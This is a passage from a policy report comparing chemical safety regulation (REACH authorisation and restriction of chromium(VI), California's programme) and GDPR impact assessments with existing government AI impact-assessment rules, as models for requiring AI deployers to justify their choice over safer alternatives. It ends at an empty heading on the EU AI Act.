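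Once the committees finish, the Commission has three months to draft a decision, and the member states vote on it. Every authorisation has a review date. The review period is typically seven years, but it is four where the evidence is limited and 12 where substitution will clearly take a long time. A firm that wants to continue has to file a new analysis of alternatives at least 18 months before the review date. The Commission can reopen an authorisation early if a new substitute appears.

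### Adequate control and the socio-economic test

Some substances do no known harm below a certain dose. If an applicant shows that exposure stays below it, the Commission must grant the authorisation, even if a substitute exists. Suppose the safe level in workplace air is 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre and the air the workers breathe contains 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre. The firm may keep using the substance, but if a suitable alternative is available, it must file a substitution plan.

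This "adequate control" route is closed to substances with no known safe level, such as hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), the lung carcinogen in chromium trioxide. Applicants have to show instead that the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The European Commission (2026) used almost exactly those words in a notice explaining why a Portuguese company may plate car parts with chromium trioxide until July 2030.

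Applicants can often show easily that the benefits of continued use outweigh the risks. Suppose a plating shop has 50 workers, each breathing one microgram of chromium(VI) per cubic metre of air. ECHA's risk committee estimates that 40 years of this exposure adds 4 in 1,000 to a worker's chance of lung cancer. For 50 workers, that is 0.2 expected cancers over 40 years, or 0.035 over a seven-year authorisation. If each cancer is valued at €5 million, the risk costs €175,000. If closing the plating line would cost €3 million, the benefits outweigh the risk by about 17 to one.

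That calculation assumes that the shop would otherwise have to close. If it could switch to a safer process for an extra €100,000 over the seven years, the benefit of keeping chromium would be only €100,000, and the risk would outweigh it. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the analysis of alternatives, which gives applicants an incentive to make the alternatives look bad.

### Applications, delays and refusals

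By mid-2025, ECHA had received applications covering 585 uses, according to *Authorisation and Restrictions* (Doyle, 2025), a presentation by the head of an ECHA risk management unit. Chromium(VI) accounted for 55% of those uses, and octyl- and nonylphenol ethoxylates, a family of detergent-like chemicals, accounted for another 25%.

Firms had filed no applications for 27 (46%) of the 59 substances on the list. This is the best sign that firms substituted before they had to apply, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the substances may have had few users in the EU. Others may have exempt uses, such as being made and consumed within a plant on the way to another product. A manufacturer can also move its plating outside the EU and import the finished parts, because authorisation does not cover substances in imported goods. Still, even a few real substitutions among the 27 would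 be more than the New Jersey reviews could show.

Refusals appear to be rare. The compliance service CDX's summary of decisions includes some refused or withdrawn applications, such as those for lead chromates and certain uses of chromium trioxide. The Commission can also grant part of what a firm asks for, as it did in February 2026 for an Italian company's use of chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026). The refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict the system is, because firms with the weakest cases may withdraw or never apply.

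The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found in 2024 that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft an authorisation decision, against the legal limit of three. Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions* reports that the Commission blamed the rise in applications and denied that the delays reflected leniency towards applicants. A firm that applied in time can keep using the substance while it waits, so delays can prolong exposure for workers and neighbours even though the applicant has the burden of proof.

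### Two weak applications in court

*Sweden v Commission* concerned two lead chromate pigments that give paint a strong yellow or red colour. The supplier, DCC Maastricht, had applied to keep selling them for uses such as machinery and road markings. During the consultation, other companies said that safer pigments were already on sale. The Commission still granted the authorisation in 2016, but limited it to cases where only the lead pigments performed well enough, and told the company's customers to explain later why they needed the pigments.

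The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019. It held that the applicant must prove that no suitable alternatives exist, and that the Commission must refuse if real uncertainty remains after it has examined the evidence. The court took the limit on performance as a sign that the Commission had not finished comparing the alternatives. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment in February 2021.

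The General Court also had to interpret "suitable". An alternative that exists only in a laboratory does not count, but one that is safer and feasible in the EU generally does, even if the applicant cannot yet use it. In that case, the Commission may still grant the authorisation if the applicant files a credible substitution plan. This is a sensible compromise for a small firm with old equipment, because it gives the firm time but does not let it use its own difficulties to argue that no suitable alternative exists.

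In the second case, a group of chromium trioxide suppliers applied on behalf of a very large number of plating companies, so that each plater would not have to write its own analysis. The risk committee found that the exposure data did not adequately represent all those sites. The socio-economic committee could not rule out that substitutes would work for some of the many products. In December 2020 the Commission granted most of the application, with conditions meant to produce better data by the next review.

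The European Parliament sued, and in *Parliament v Commission* (2023) the Court of Justice annulled most of the authorisation. It held that the Commission could not use conditions and a later review to repair an application that had not met the test. But the Court kept the authorisation in force for up to a year to avoid a sudden halt in use. By the time of the judgment, platers had been using chromium trioxide for more than five years after the sunset date, and no one had properly shown that they were entitled to.

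The breadth of the application caused much of this trouble. An applicant who combines hundreds of products into one "use" can point to the one in which chromium is hardest to replace, perhaps a part for an aircraft engine, and ask to continue using it in all of them. A narrower description lets a committee ask whether a particular tap or shock absorber needs chromium. However, it also means more applications, and the committees had limited time.

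### Chromium(VI) moves to a restriction

Five months after the judgment, the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a different kind of rule for chromium(VI), called a restriction. Under a restriction, the authorities have to show that a risk is unacceptable before they ban or limit the substance for everyone at once. Doyle reports that the Commission did this because it had received far more applications than it predicted when it listed the substances, and because it no longer thought authorisation suitable for protecting health or promoting substitution.

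The restriction ECHA proposed in April 2025 would ban chromium(VI) unless the use falls into one of six categories and the firm meets limits on emissions and worker exposure. The categories include plating on metal and plastic, so they seem to cover most of what platers do now. Under ECHA's plan, the restricted substances would then come off the authorisation list.

A plater who meets the limits would not have to show that there is no alternative. The restriction moves down the order of preference, from a duty to look for substitutes to a duty to install better ventilation and filters. It may still save more lives than authorisation did. EuChemS Magazine's *ECHA advances proposal to limit harmful chromium(VI) uses* gives an estimate of up to 195 cancer cases avoided each year. ECHA also considered a stricter version but found its cost disproportionate to the benefit, according to Sagentia's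 *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium VI substances*.

The change also moves work from firms to the regulator. ECHA had to collect its own evidence on exposure, costs and alternatives, and only about 30% of the companies that use chromium(VI) in the EU responded to its requests. After seeing ECHA's first findings, the Commission widened the proposal to include barium chromate, which was not on the authorisation list, in case firms switched to it.

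The restriction is close to a decision. ECHA's socio-economic committee consulted on a draft opinion covering thirteen compounds between June and August 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). It adopted a final opinion in favour of restriction on 19 November, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *Európska chemická agentúra podporila obmedzenia večných chemikálií*. The Commission normally has three months to draft the legal text, and member states then vote on it. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) describes these steps for PFAS, another group of chemicals. ECHA has proposed an 18-month transition after that, so the restriction is unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

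Until then the old system continues. At their March 2026 meetings, ECHA's committees agreed 11 draft opinions on applications, all about chromium(VI), according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026). The Commission has extended many chromium authorisations to July 2030, so their holders presumably do not have to file a new analysis of alternatives in the meantime.

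In 2020 the Commission announced a full revision of REACH, which was to include changes to authorisation. In May 2025 Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission vice-president, said he wanted "fewer individual authorisations" and more general restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”*. The Commission's internal review board rejected a first version of the revision that September. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be under consideration.

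The law on authorisation is therefore unchanged, but the Commission is taking the substances behind more than half of the applications out of its scope. Restrictions have problems too. A Council of the EU note, *Регламентът REACH* (2026), reports that 16% of the restricted substances checked in 2,603 inspections across 29 countries did not comply. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner quoted in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), says that more than ten years can pass between the first concern about a substance and its restriction, and that firms may then switch to a similar but less studied substance.

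### California's Safer Consumer Products programme

California has tried a version in which the firm does the analysis and the regulator decides how to respond. The state passed a green chemistry law in 2008 and adopted rules to implement it in 2013. The Department of Toxic Substances Control picks a "priority product", a type of consumer product that contains a particular harmful chemical. Manufacturers then have to study whether they can remove or replace the chemical or redesign the product. The department can do nothing, require more information or a label, or restrict or ban sales. *Material Concerns* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes these steps.

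| | REACH authorisation | REACH restriction | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before anyone proves anything | Use is illegal after the sunset date, unless an application is pending | Use continues | Sales continue |
| Who has to make the case | The firm, for each use | The authorities | The department, to list the product |
| Firm's analysis of alternatives | Required to get permission | Not required | Required after listing |
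| Outcome | Time-limited permission or refusal | Ban or limits for everyone | Anything from no action to a sales ban |

The weakness of the California programme is that it is slow. The department held workshops on 1,4-dioxane, a toxic by-product in shampoos and detergents, in 2019. It published a draft technical assessment in 2024 and proposed a listing in January 2026. The department typically has a year to finish such a rule, so the listing may come more than seven years after the workshops. Manufacturers do not have to start their analyses until then, and they can keep selling the products in the meantime.

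The slow part comes before the manufacturer does anything, because the department has to justify each listing. A 2022 state law lets the department skip the manufacturer's analysis and act directly where published studies have already compared the alternatives, which saves time for well-studied products but does not shorten the listing. Because the department can respond to an analysis with anything from no action to a ban, a manufacturer has little reason to report a good alternative prominently. Under REACH, an applicant who plays down alternatives at least risks a challenge from the company that sells them.

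### What an AI version would need

Copying REACH authorisation for AI would require a list of what needs permission, a deadline after which use without permission is illegal, and a committee able to judge applicants' comparisons with alternatives.

The list would be the hardest part to write. Chromium trioxide has a fixed formula, so an entry written in 2013 still describes the same substance today. An AI developer, however, can replace a model without changing its product name, or rename a model that has barely changed. Developers could also release several new versions in the time it takes to list one. Listing models by name would encourage the use of unlisted equivalents of barium chromate, such as lightly retrained copies.

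A regulator could instead list models by measured ability, for example every model that scores above a set threshold at finding and exploiting software flaws. This would catch renamed copies, but the threshold would need frequent revision, and a general-purpose model might cross it because of abilities unrelated to its use. A housing association that uses such a model to sort repair messages would need permission because of an ability it never uses. That may be the right result if a smaller model would do, but nearly everyone who uses a capable model would then have to apply.

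Listing uses and access looks more workable. An entry might be "an AI agent that can make payments without a person approving each one". That description still applies when the model changes, and REACH already authorises substances for particular uses. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* similarly borrows from REACH only for well-defined applications, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, and accepts that the approach might suit only a few uses.

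The list would have to be short. Applications covering 585 uses over about twelve years strained ECHA, a specialised agency with two standing committees. An entry that covered every company with an agent answering customers could produce thousands of applications in the first year. If developers applied on their customers' behalf to reduce the number, one application would cover many workplaces with data from only a few, as happened with chromium trioxide.

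The adequate control route could be adapted to reduce the load. A deployer could get permission without ruling out every alternative if it showed that its system could not do more than a set amount of damage, for example because the system can open no more than 50 files and make no payments. Other deployers would have to prove that no suitable alternative exists. This would reward deployers for cutting a system's access, which is inconvenient and saves them little money.

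An AI rule should also treat the deadline differently. REACH lets existing users continue while they wait for a decision, because a sudden stop could close a factory. Nobody depends on an AI system that is not yet in use, so an AI rule could make new deployers wait, as long as decisions came within weeks. With delays like the Commission's, a deployer would get permission for a system that its supplier had already replaced.

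A committee for AI could not rely on documents alone. Both court cases arose because the Commission granted an authorisation despite its own or the committees' doubts about the applicant's evidence. With AI, the committee could often settle such doubts by running the smaller model on the applicant's task, which takes days, whereas testing a new coating for durability can take years. A consultation would also help, since suppliers of small models have an interest in showing that theirs is good enough. The committee would have to test their claims too, because these are no more reliable than the applicant's.

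## Testing necessity and proportionality under data protection law

Many organisations that use AI in Europe already have to compare their plans with less harmful alternatives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. This requirement depends on the activity and its risk, so a supplier cannot avoid it by renaming a model, as it could under a REACH-style list.

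The GDPR also makes it unlawful to use personal data unnecessarily. An organisation can therefore write a complete assessment and still break the law if it could reasonably have achieved its aim with less data. New Jersey's chemical rule and the National Environmental Policy Act require analysis but contain no comparable prohibition.

### What triggers an assessment, and what goes in it

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a housing association runs a supplier's AI system on its tenants' messages, the association is normally the controller. Article 35 requires the controller to do the assessment before it starts using the data, if that use is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The GDPR gives three examples of high-risk use: automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects,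 large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

For other cases, regulators have published nine warning signs, including new technology, vulnerable people and the combining of datasets. The controller usually has to do an assessment when two are present. An AI agent that reads tenants' files would show at least two, since the technology is new and some tenants are vulnerable. Thomas Helbing's *Necessity of a data protection impact assessment*, a lawyer's guide, adds that the controller should record this preliminary check even if it concludes that no assessment is needed.

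Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official title, sets four minimum contents:

- a description of the planned use of data and its purposes;
- an assessment of necessity and proportionality in relation to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people;
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, but the controller remains responsible, as Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)* explains. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the plan.

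A weakness of this consultation is that the controller itself judges whether a high risk remains, so an organisation that trusts its own safeguards never has to consult.

Failing to do a required data protection impact assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' article *WP29 proposes DPIA guidelines shedding light on high-risk processing* (2017). The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's basic principles, which include using no more data than necessary, is twice that.

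### The test as a comparison of alternatives

The necessity and proportionality test works as an alternatives analysis in four steps. The controller defines its aim, lists less intrusive ways of reaching it and checks whether any of them would work. If none would, the controller weighs the benefit against the intrusion.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out detailed steps for firms that rely on a "legitimate interest" to use data without consent. Under its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. An aim such as "to use AI in tenant services" would probably be too vague. The opinion also quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who wrote in a case about Meta that it is not enough for the data to be useful to the controller.

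Suppose a housing association receives 200 urgent repair messages a year and wants a contractor to have each one within an hour. It tests three options:

| Option | Personal data used | Urgent messages that arrive late each year |
|---|---|---|
| Web form with fixed categories | Name, address, category | 18 |
| Model that sorts messages | Name, address, message | 8 |
| Agent that reads tenants' files | The same, plus health notes, rent arrears and past complaints | 4 |

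If the association has decided in advance that ten late messages a year are tolerable, the sorting model is sufficient and the agent's access to files is unnecessary. If an alternative has to match the agent's result, neither alternative qualifies. The association then has to weigh four late repairs a year against a system that reads the health notes of everyone who writes in. It could reasonably decide either way, since one of those four repairs might be a gas leak.

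The outcome depends on how good an alternative has to be, and European authorities have not settled on one answer. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive option would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote, it also quotes a much lower standard from the Advocate General's opinion in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. Under that standard, an alternative need only "perform adequately", even if the central register was more effective or more convenient. The Court itself, however, accepted a central register that held only the necessary data, if centralising the data let officials apply residence law more effectively.

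For AI, a standard of "just as effectively" would nearly always favour the more powerful system, because it will do slightly better on some test. A standard of "adequately" only works if someone has decided what is adequate before seeing the results.

Sometimes the less intrusive option is to ask people. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered a Dutch tennis association that had given members' details to sponsors for payment. It noted that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed.

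### The Swedish school register

Sweden's first GDPR fine, in August 2019, concerned a school in Skellefteå. The school board had used a camera and facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. According to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, the board reasoned that the register took ten minutes a lesson and that automating it would save 17,280 hours a year. That implies more than 100,000 lessons a year, so the board presumably assumed that the school would use the system for every class.

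The school board obtained guardians' explicit consent, let pupils stay out of the trial, and kept the data on a computer with no internet connection in a locked cabinet. Despite these added safeguards, the Swedish Data Protection Authority found in *Facial recognition used to monitor the attendance of students* that the board had used more personal data, more intrusively, than it needed to monitor attendance. The authority also rejected the consent, because pupils depend on their school and cannot freely refuse.

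The Swedish pilot also tried radio tags as an alternative, but pupils often forgot them, Vale reports in *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North*. Under a "just as effectively" standard, the board might have argued that tags had failed. But teachers could still call out names, which plainly works. The authority did not accept the hours saved by facial recognition as a reason to reject roll call, so its approach resembles the strictest feasibility test in chemical safety, which treats an option as feasible if it works.

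The authority fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), 2% of the maximum for a Swedish public body. The board had not consulted the authority because its own risk assessment concluded that there was no high risk. The authority found that the assessment covered neither the risks to the pupils nor whether the intrusion was proportionate.

### The Bridges case

The best-known British case on AI and impact assessments covers alternatives less than one might expect. South Wales Police scanned people's faces on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018, and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was present both times, sued the force.

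In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the judges set out the four questions that British courts ask when a public body interferes with a right:

1. Is the objective important enough?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to it?
3. Could the body have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the objective"?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the interests of the community?

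The third question sets a standard between the two European ones, since an alternative may be somewhat less effective than the chosen measure, but not unacceptably so. But Bridges's lawyers did not argue that question on appeal, and the judges did not address whether officers with photographs could have done the job.

The judges did consider the fair balance, and they ruled against Bridges on that point. The police scan had led to two arrests on the first day, and on the second it identified a man who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The effect on Bridges was negligible, and the judges held that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too. They left open whether that would also apply to a challenge to a general policy.

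This reasoning fits badly with hazard analysis, which counts how many people a release could reach. The force's procedure allowed up to one false alert for every 1,000 faces, so scanning 50,000 people could produce 50 false alerts, even if officers dismissed most of them. An AI system that slightly harms each of a million people might pass a test based only on the harm to one person.

Bridges still won the case. The law left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the system. The force had assumed in its impact assessment that it was not infringing anyone's right to privacy, so the judges found that it had failed to assess the risks properly. The lower court had thought the same assessment was barely adequate, according to Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*. The force's documents were also inconsistent. An earlier privacy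 assessment allowed the watchlist to include people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police, and the later one did not mention them.

The judges also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was less accurate for women and ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. Deployers comparing AI systems will face the same obstacle, but under this ruling a supplier's refusal to disclose information does not excuse a public body from investigating further.

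### Decisions that turned on an alternative

Other decisions rely more directly on the availability of a less intrusive option. In February 2020 an administrative court in Marseille annulled a plan for facial recognition gates at two French high schools. The region had not shown that staff checking badges, with ordinary cameras if necessary, would be insufficient. In February 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the working hours of more than 2,000 employees. Serco had not shown why it needed them when ID cards or fobs were available.

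In September 2025 Australia's privacy commissioner ruled against the retailer Kmart, which had tried to catch refund fraud by scanning the face of everyone who entered 28 of its stores. The commissioner found that Kmart had less intrusive ways to tackle the fraud, that the system was of limited use, and that the intrusion was disproportionate. Australian law differs from the GDPR, but the reasoning is much the same. Kmart had stopped using the system in 2022, three years before the ruling.

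A safer alternative can be the same technology with less access to personal data, as with facial recognition at airports. In 2024 the EDPB compared ways of storing the facial data of passengers who agree to board by face scan. It accepted only designs in which passengers keep their data themselves or hold the only key to their data in a central store. In November 2025 Spain's regulator fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million over the impact assessments for its facial recognition system.

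Nearly all of these decisions concern face or fingerprint recognition, which is easy to compare with familiar alternatives, such as badges, that worked well for decades. No regulator appears to have ruled that a firm should have used a smaller language model, and a regulator would find that harder to judge without tests.

### Personal data in AI models

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) opinion on AI models comes closest to safer-alternatives analysis. Ireland's regulator had asked how the GDPR applies to developers who train models on personal data. The EDPB considers using personal data unnecessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. It also says regulators should ask whether the developer considered anonymous data and, if it decided against using it, why.

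The burden of proof is on the developer. If a developer claims that its model is anonymous but its documents do not let the regulator confirm this, the regulator can find a breach on that ground alone. The EDPB suggests that regulators review any impact assessment, any decision not to do one, and test results, including who ran the tests and how.

However, the opinion blurs the order of preference used in chemical safety. Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass the necessity test even if the personal data stay in the model, whereas a chemical regulator would count such safeguards separately from removing the hazard. The opinion is also guidance, and leaves each case to national regulators. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate and expects developers to find the necessity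 step difficult.

### How well organisations do the assessments

Because organisations do not generally have to file or publish their assessments, there seems to be no reliable figure for how many they write, how many they finish late or how many compare real alternatives. This lack of data is a serious gap, given that the duty is more than eight years old.

In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), Leonardo Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of how privacy impact assessments work in practice under the GDPR and other laws. Only four of the studies were quantitative, and the reviewers found weaknesses in the methods of the qualitative ones. They concluded that there was still too little evidence on the assessments' uptake and effectiveness.

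The decided cases suggest what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence about the average case because regulators investigate the worst examples. The Swedish school board skipped the proportionality question, and the Welsh police started from a false premise. In 2024 the Information Commissioner closed an investigation of My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app, only after Snap had reviewed the chatbot's risks more thoroughly. By then the chatbot had been available to all Snapchat users for about a year.

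### Changes under the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The EDPB would draw up lists of activities that do and do not need an impact assessment, along with a common template and method for the assessments, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) notes that an EU-wide list would replace the national ones. Assessments would still have to include the same four elements, including necessity and proportionality.

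The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor support the lists but object to the Commission being able to modify them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, worries that wider exemptions would weaken prior consultation and leave risk assessment to the organisations themselves. The worry is reasonable, although an activity on the exempt list would still have to be necessary. The template could also improve matters if it had a compulsory field for the alternatives considered and the reason for rejecting each one, which would have made it harder for the Swedish board to leave the question out.

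The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the single list of high-risk activities and the common templates, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). It also contains a new article on AI, which could matter more. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that firms that train or use AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data. That account comes largely from noyb, a campaign group that opposes the change and may describe it in the strongest terms.

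A presumption of this kind would settle most of the weighing step in the firm's favour. It might also settle necessity, depending on the final wording. The Commission's original version covered only processing that is "necessary", so one could still argue that a less intrusive system would be enough. Without that condition, the assessment of alternatives would become an analysis-only mandate for much of AI.

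None of this is law yet. Talks begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), a deadline that now looks optimistic.

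### The precedent for AI

The GDPR's main advantage as a model is the rule behind the paperwork. If a controller's assessment identifies a less intrusive option that works, the assessment is evidence against the controller, and the regulator can order it to stop the processing. The drawback is that a cautious controller may prefer not to look very hard for such options. REACH partly addresses this problem by inviting suppliers of substitutes to comment. The GDPR's Article 35 requires controllers to ask the people affected for their views only "where appropriate", and it gives competitors no role.

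The GDPR does not cover all the hazards of AI. An agent that maintains a company's software may handle almost no personal data and still delete a production database or help an attacker get into other firms' systems. Article 35 would probably not apply to it. The AI Act's separate fundamental rights impact assessment covers people's rights more broadly.

The test can also favour the less safe option, because it ranks options by how much they intrude on privacy. Suppose a housing association can choose between an agent that has access only to account numbers but can issue refunds, and a search tool that shows a clerk tenants' names and messages but cannot change anything. An assessment limited to privacy would favour the agent because it uses less personal data, even though an attacker who took control of it could steal money.

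A deployer that handles personal data already has to write a document describing its purpose and justifying its choice before it starts. Adding questions about the system's powers and abilities to that document would take much less work than a separate procedure. But a regulator could not enforce the answers in the same way, because no general law forbids a deployer from giving an AI system more power than the task needs.

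## What AI rules already ask about alternatives

Some AI rules already make organisations say whether they considered an alternative, though most of these rules apply only to government departments. The rules differ in what counts as an alternative, who checks the answer and whether a poor answer has any consequence.

### US federal guidance

The *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the manage function, an organisation should consider the resources it needs to control AI risks "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods", to make harm less likely or less severe.

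An organisation could meet this item by comparing its AI agent with a web form, without considering a smaller model or the same model with fewer permissions. The comparison may also come late. NIST expects most users to start with the map function, which should tell them enough for a first "go/no-go decision", and then move on to measure and manage. A team that works in that order could finish testing its chosen system before it reaches the item on alternatives. NIST allows any order, though, so a team could consider alternatives first.

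In a comment on a draft of the framework, the ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including on non-AI alternatives. Non-AI alternatives appear once in the published core. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for AI that affected people's safety or rights. Only agencies that could not quantify the benefits, such as time or money saved, had to show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies". Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, and OMB rescinded the memo four months later.

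The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), drops the comparison with "alternative strategies". Agencies must now describe the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and the potential impacts of "using or not using AI". The new requirement is broader in one respect, because it seems to apply whether or not the agency can quantify the benefit, but the comparison is much easier.

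Suppose an agency takes 30 days to process a benefits form. An AI agent would cut that to two days, and a better web form would cut it to four. The case for the AI agent looks strong compared with the existing process, because it saves 28 days. The agency never has to mention that the web form would save 26 days without giving an AI system access to anyone's records.

The two memos also differ on when an agency should stop using AI. In 2024 OMB told agencies not to use AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. Under the 2025 memo, they must stop if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". An agency can usually find some mitigation, such as a filter or a human reviewer, so the newer test makes it easier to rely on add-on safeguards.

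An independent reviewer within the agency must examine the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. An agency could therefore run a pilot, train its staff on the system and only then compare it with the old process. For systems that agencies buy, the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that agencies and vendors have found it hard to tell at what stage of the purchase the assessment should happen.

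The 2025 memo gives agencies a small incentive to choose simpler technology. It covers even the simplest AI systems, but it does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. An agency that replaces a model with such software therefore no longer has to do the assessment.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada asks about alternatives more directly. Federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the questionnaire in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside peer review. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design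 and again before the system goes live, and they must publish the final version.

The question about alternatives is "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" A department that answers yes must explain why it preferred automation. Another question asks what would happen if the department did not deploy the system. Both questions may date from the directive's third review, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* proposed new questions about an institution's reasons for automating.

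One published answer comes from the department that runs employment insurance. When new information arrives about a past claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close the claims in the last group and send the others to officers.

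In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada answered "Yes" to the question about alternatives, which added no points to its risk score. It said it preferred automation because the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on the cases that mattered most, but its explanation did not name an alternative. It gave the same explanation, word for word, in answer to five other questions, including one about the effect on people's rights.

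The department could have discussed several alternatives. Officers could have closed old claims under a fixed rule, for example when the new information would change the benefit by less than a few dollars. The department could also have hired temporary staff. The model is a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees and is a modest technology by current standards. The department may therefore have made a reasonable choice, but readers cannot tell from the assessment.

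According to the assessment, the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are unchanged. In that case, if the department closed 100,000 of them, it would wrongly close about 10,000, and some of those people would be owed money. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, which would not show how many closures were wrong. To compare the model with a fixed rule, the department would have had to decide which figure it meant.

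The system scored 30 points, which put it at the lowest impact level, where no peer review is required. The scoring gives departments little reason to take the question about alternatives seriously. In the current version, the whole project section, which covers the reasons for automating, can add at most 22 of a possible 169 points. The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. Taken literally, this instruction could let a department answer "Yes" when it does not know whether anyone considered an alternative.

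One assessment is little evidence of how departments answer in general. But under Canada's publication rule, anyone can compare it with others on the *Open Government Portal*, including assessments by the veterans, immigration and border agencies.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a similar impact assessment for federal agencies, with a section on non-AI alternatives. According to its guidance, these may be cheaper, safer or more reliable than AI. The section comes near the beginning, after agencies describe the problem they want to solve. This order makes it harder for them to define the problem as a lack of AI.

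Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of algorithmic tools that affect the public. The template has separate fields for the previous process and for the alternatives considered. The alternatives field is open-ended, so a department could list a simpler model there as well as a paper form. That makes it the broadest of the government questions, but departments publish the record after they have made their choice.

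| Rule | Alternative named | Who checks the answer | If the answer is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Non-AI systems, approaches or methods | Nobody | Nothing |
| OMB memo, 2025 | The agency's existing process | A reviewer in the same agency | The agency must stop if it has not met the minimum practices |
| Canada | Non-automated processes | The secretariat oversees compliance, and the public can read the result | At most a slightly higher risk score |
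| Australia | Non-AI options | Mainly the agency itself | More senior review if the overall risk is high |
| United Kingdom | Any | Readers of the published record | Possible embarrassment |

None of these rules requires a government body to adopt an alternative it finds safer. OMB can make an agency stop using a system, but an agency can meet the documentation requirement with a weak comparison.

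### The EU AI Act

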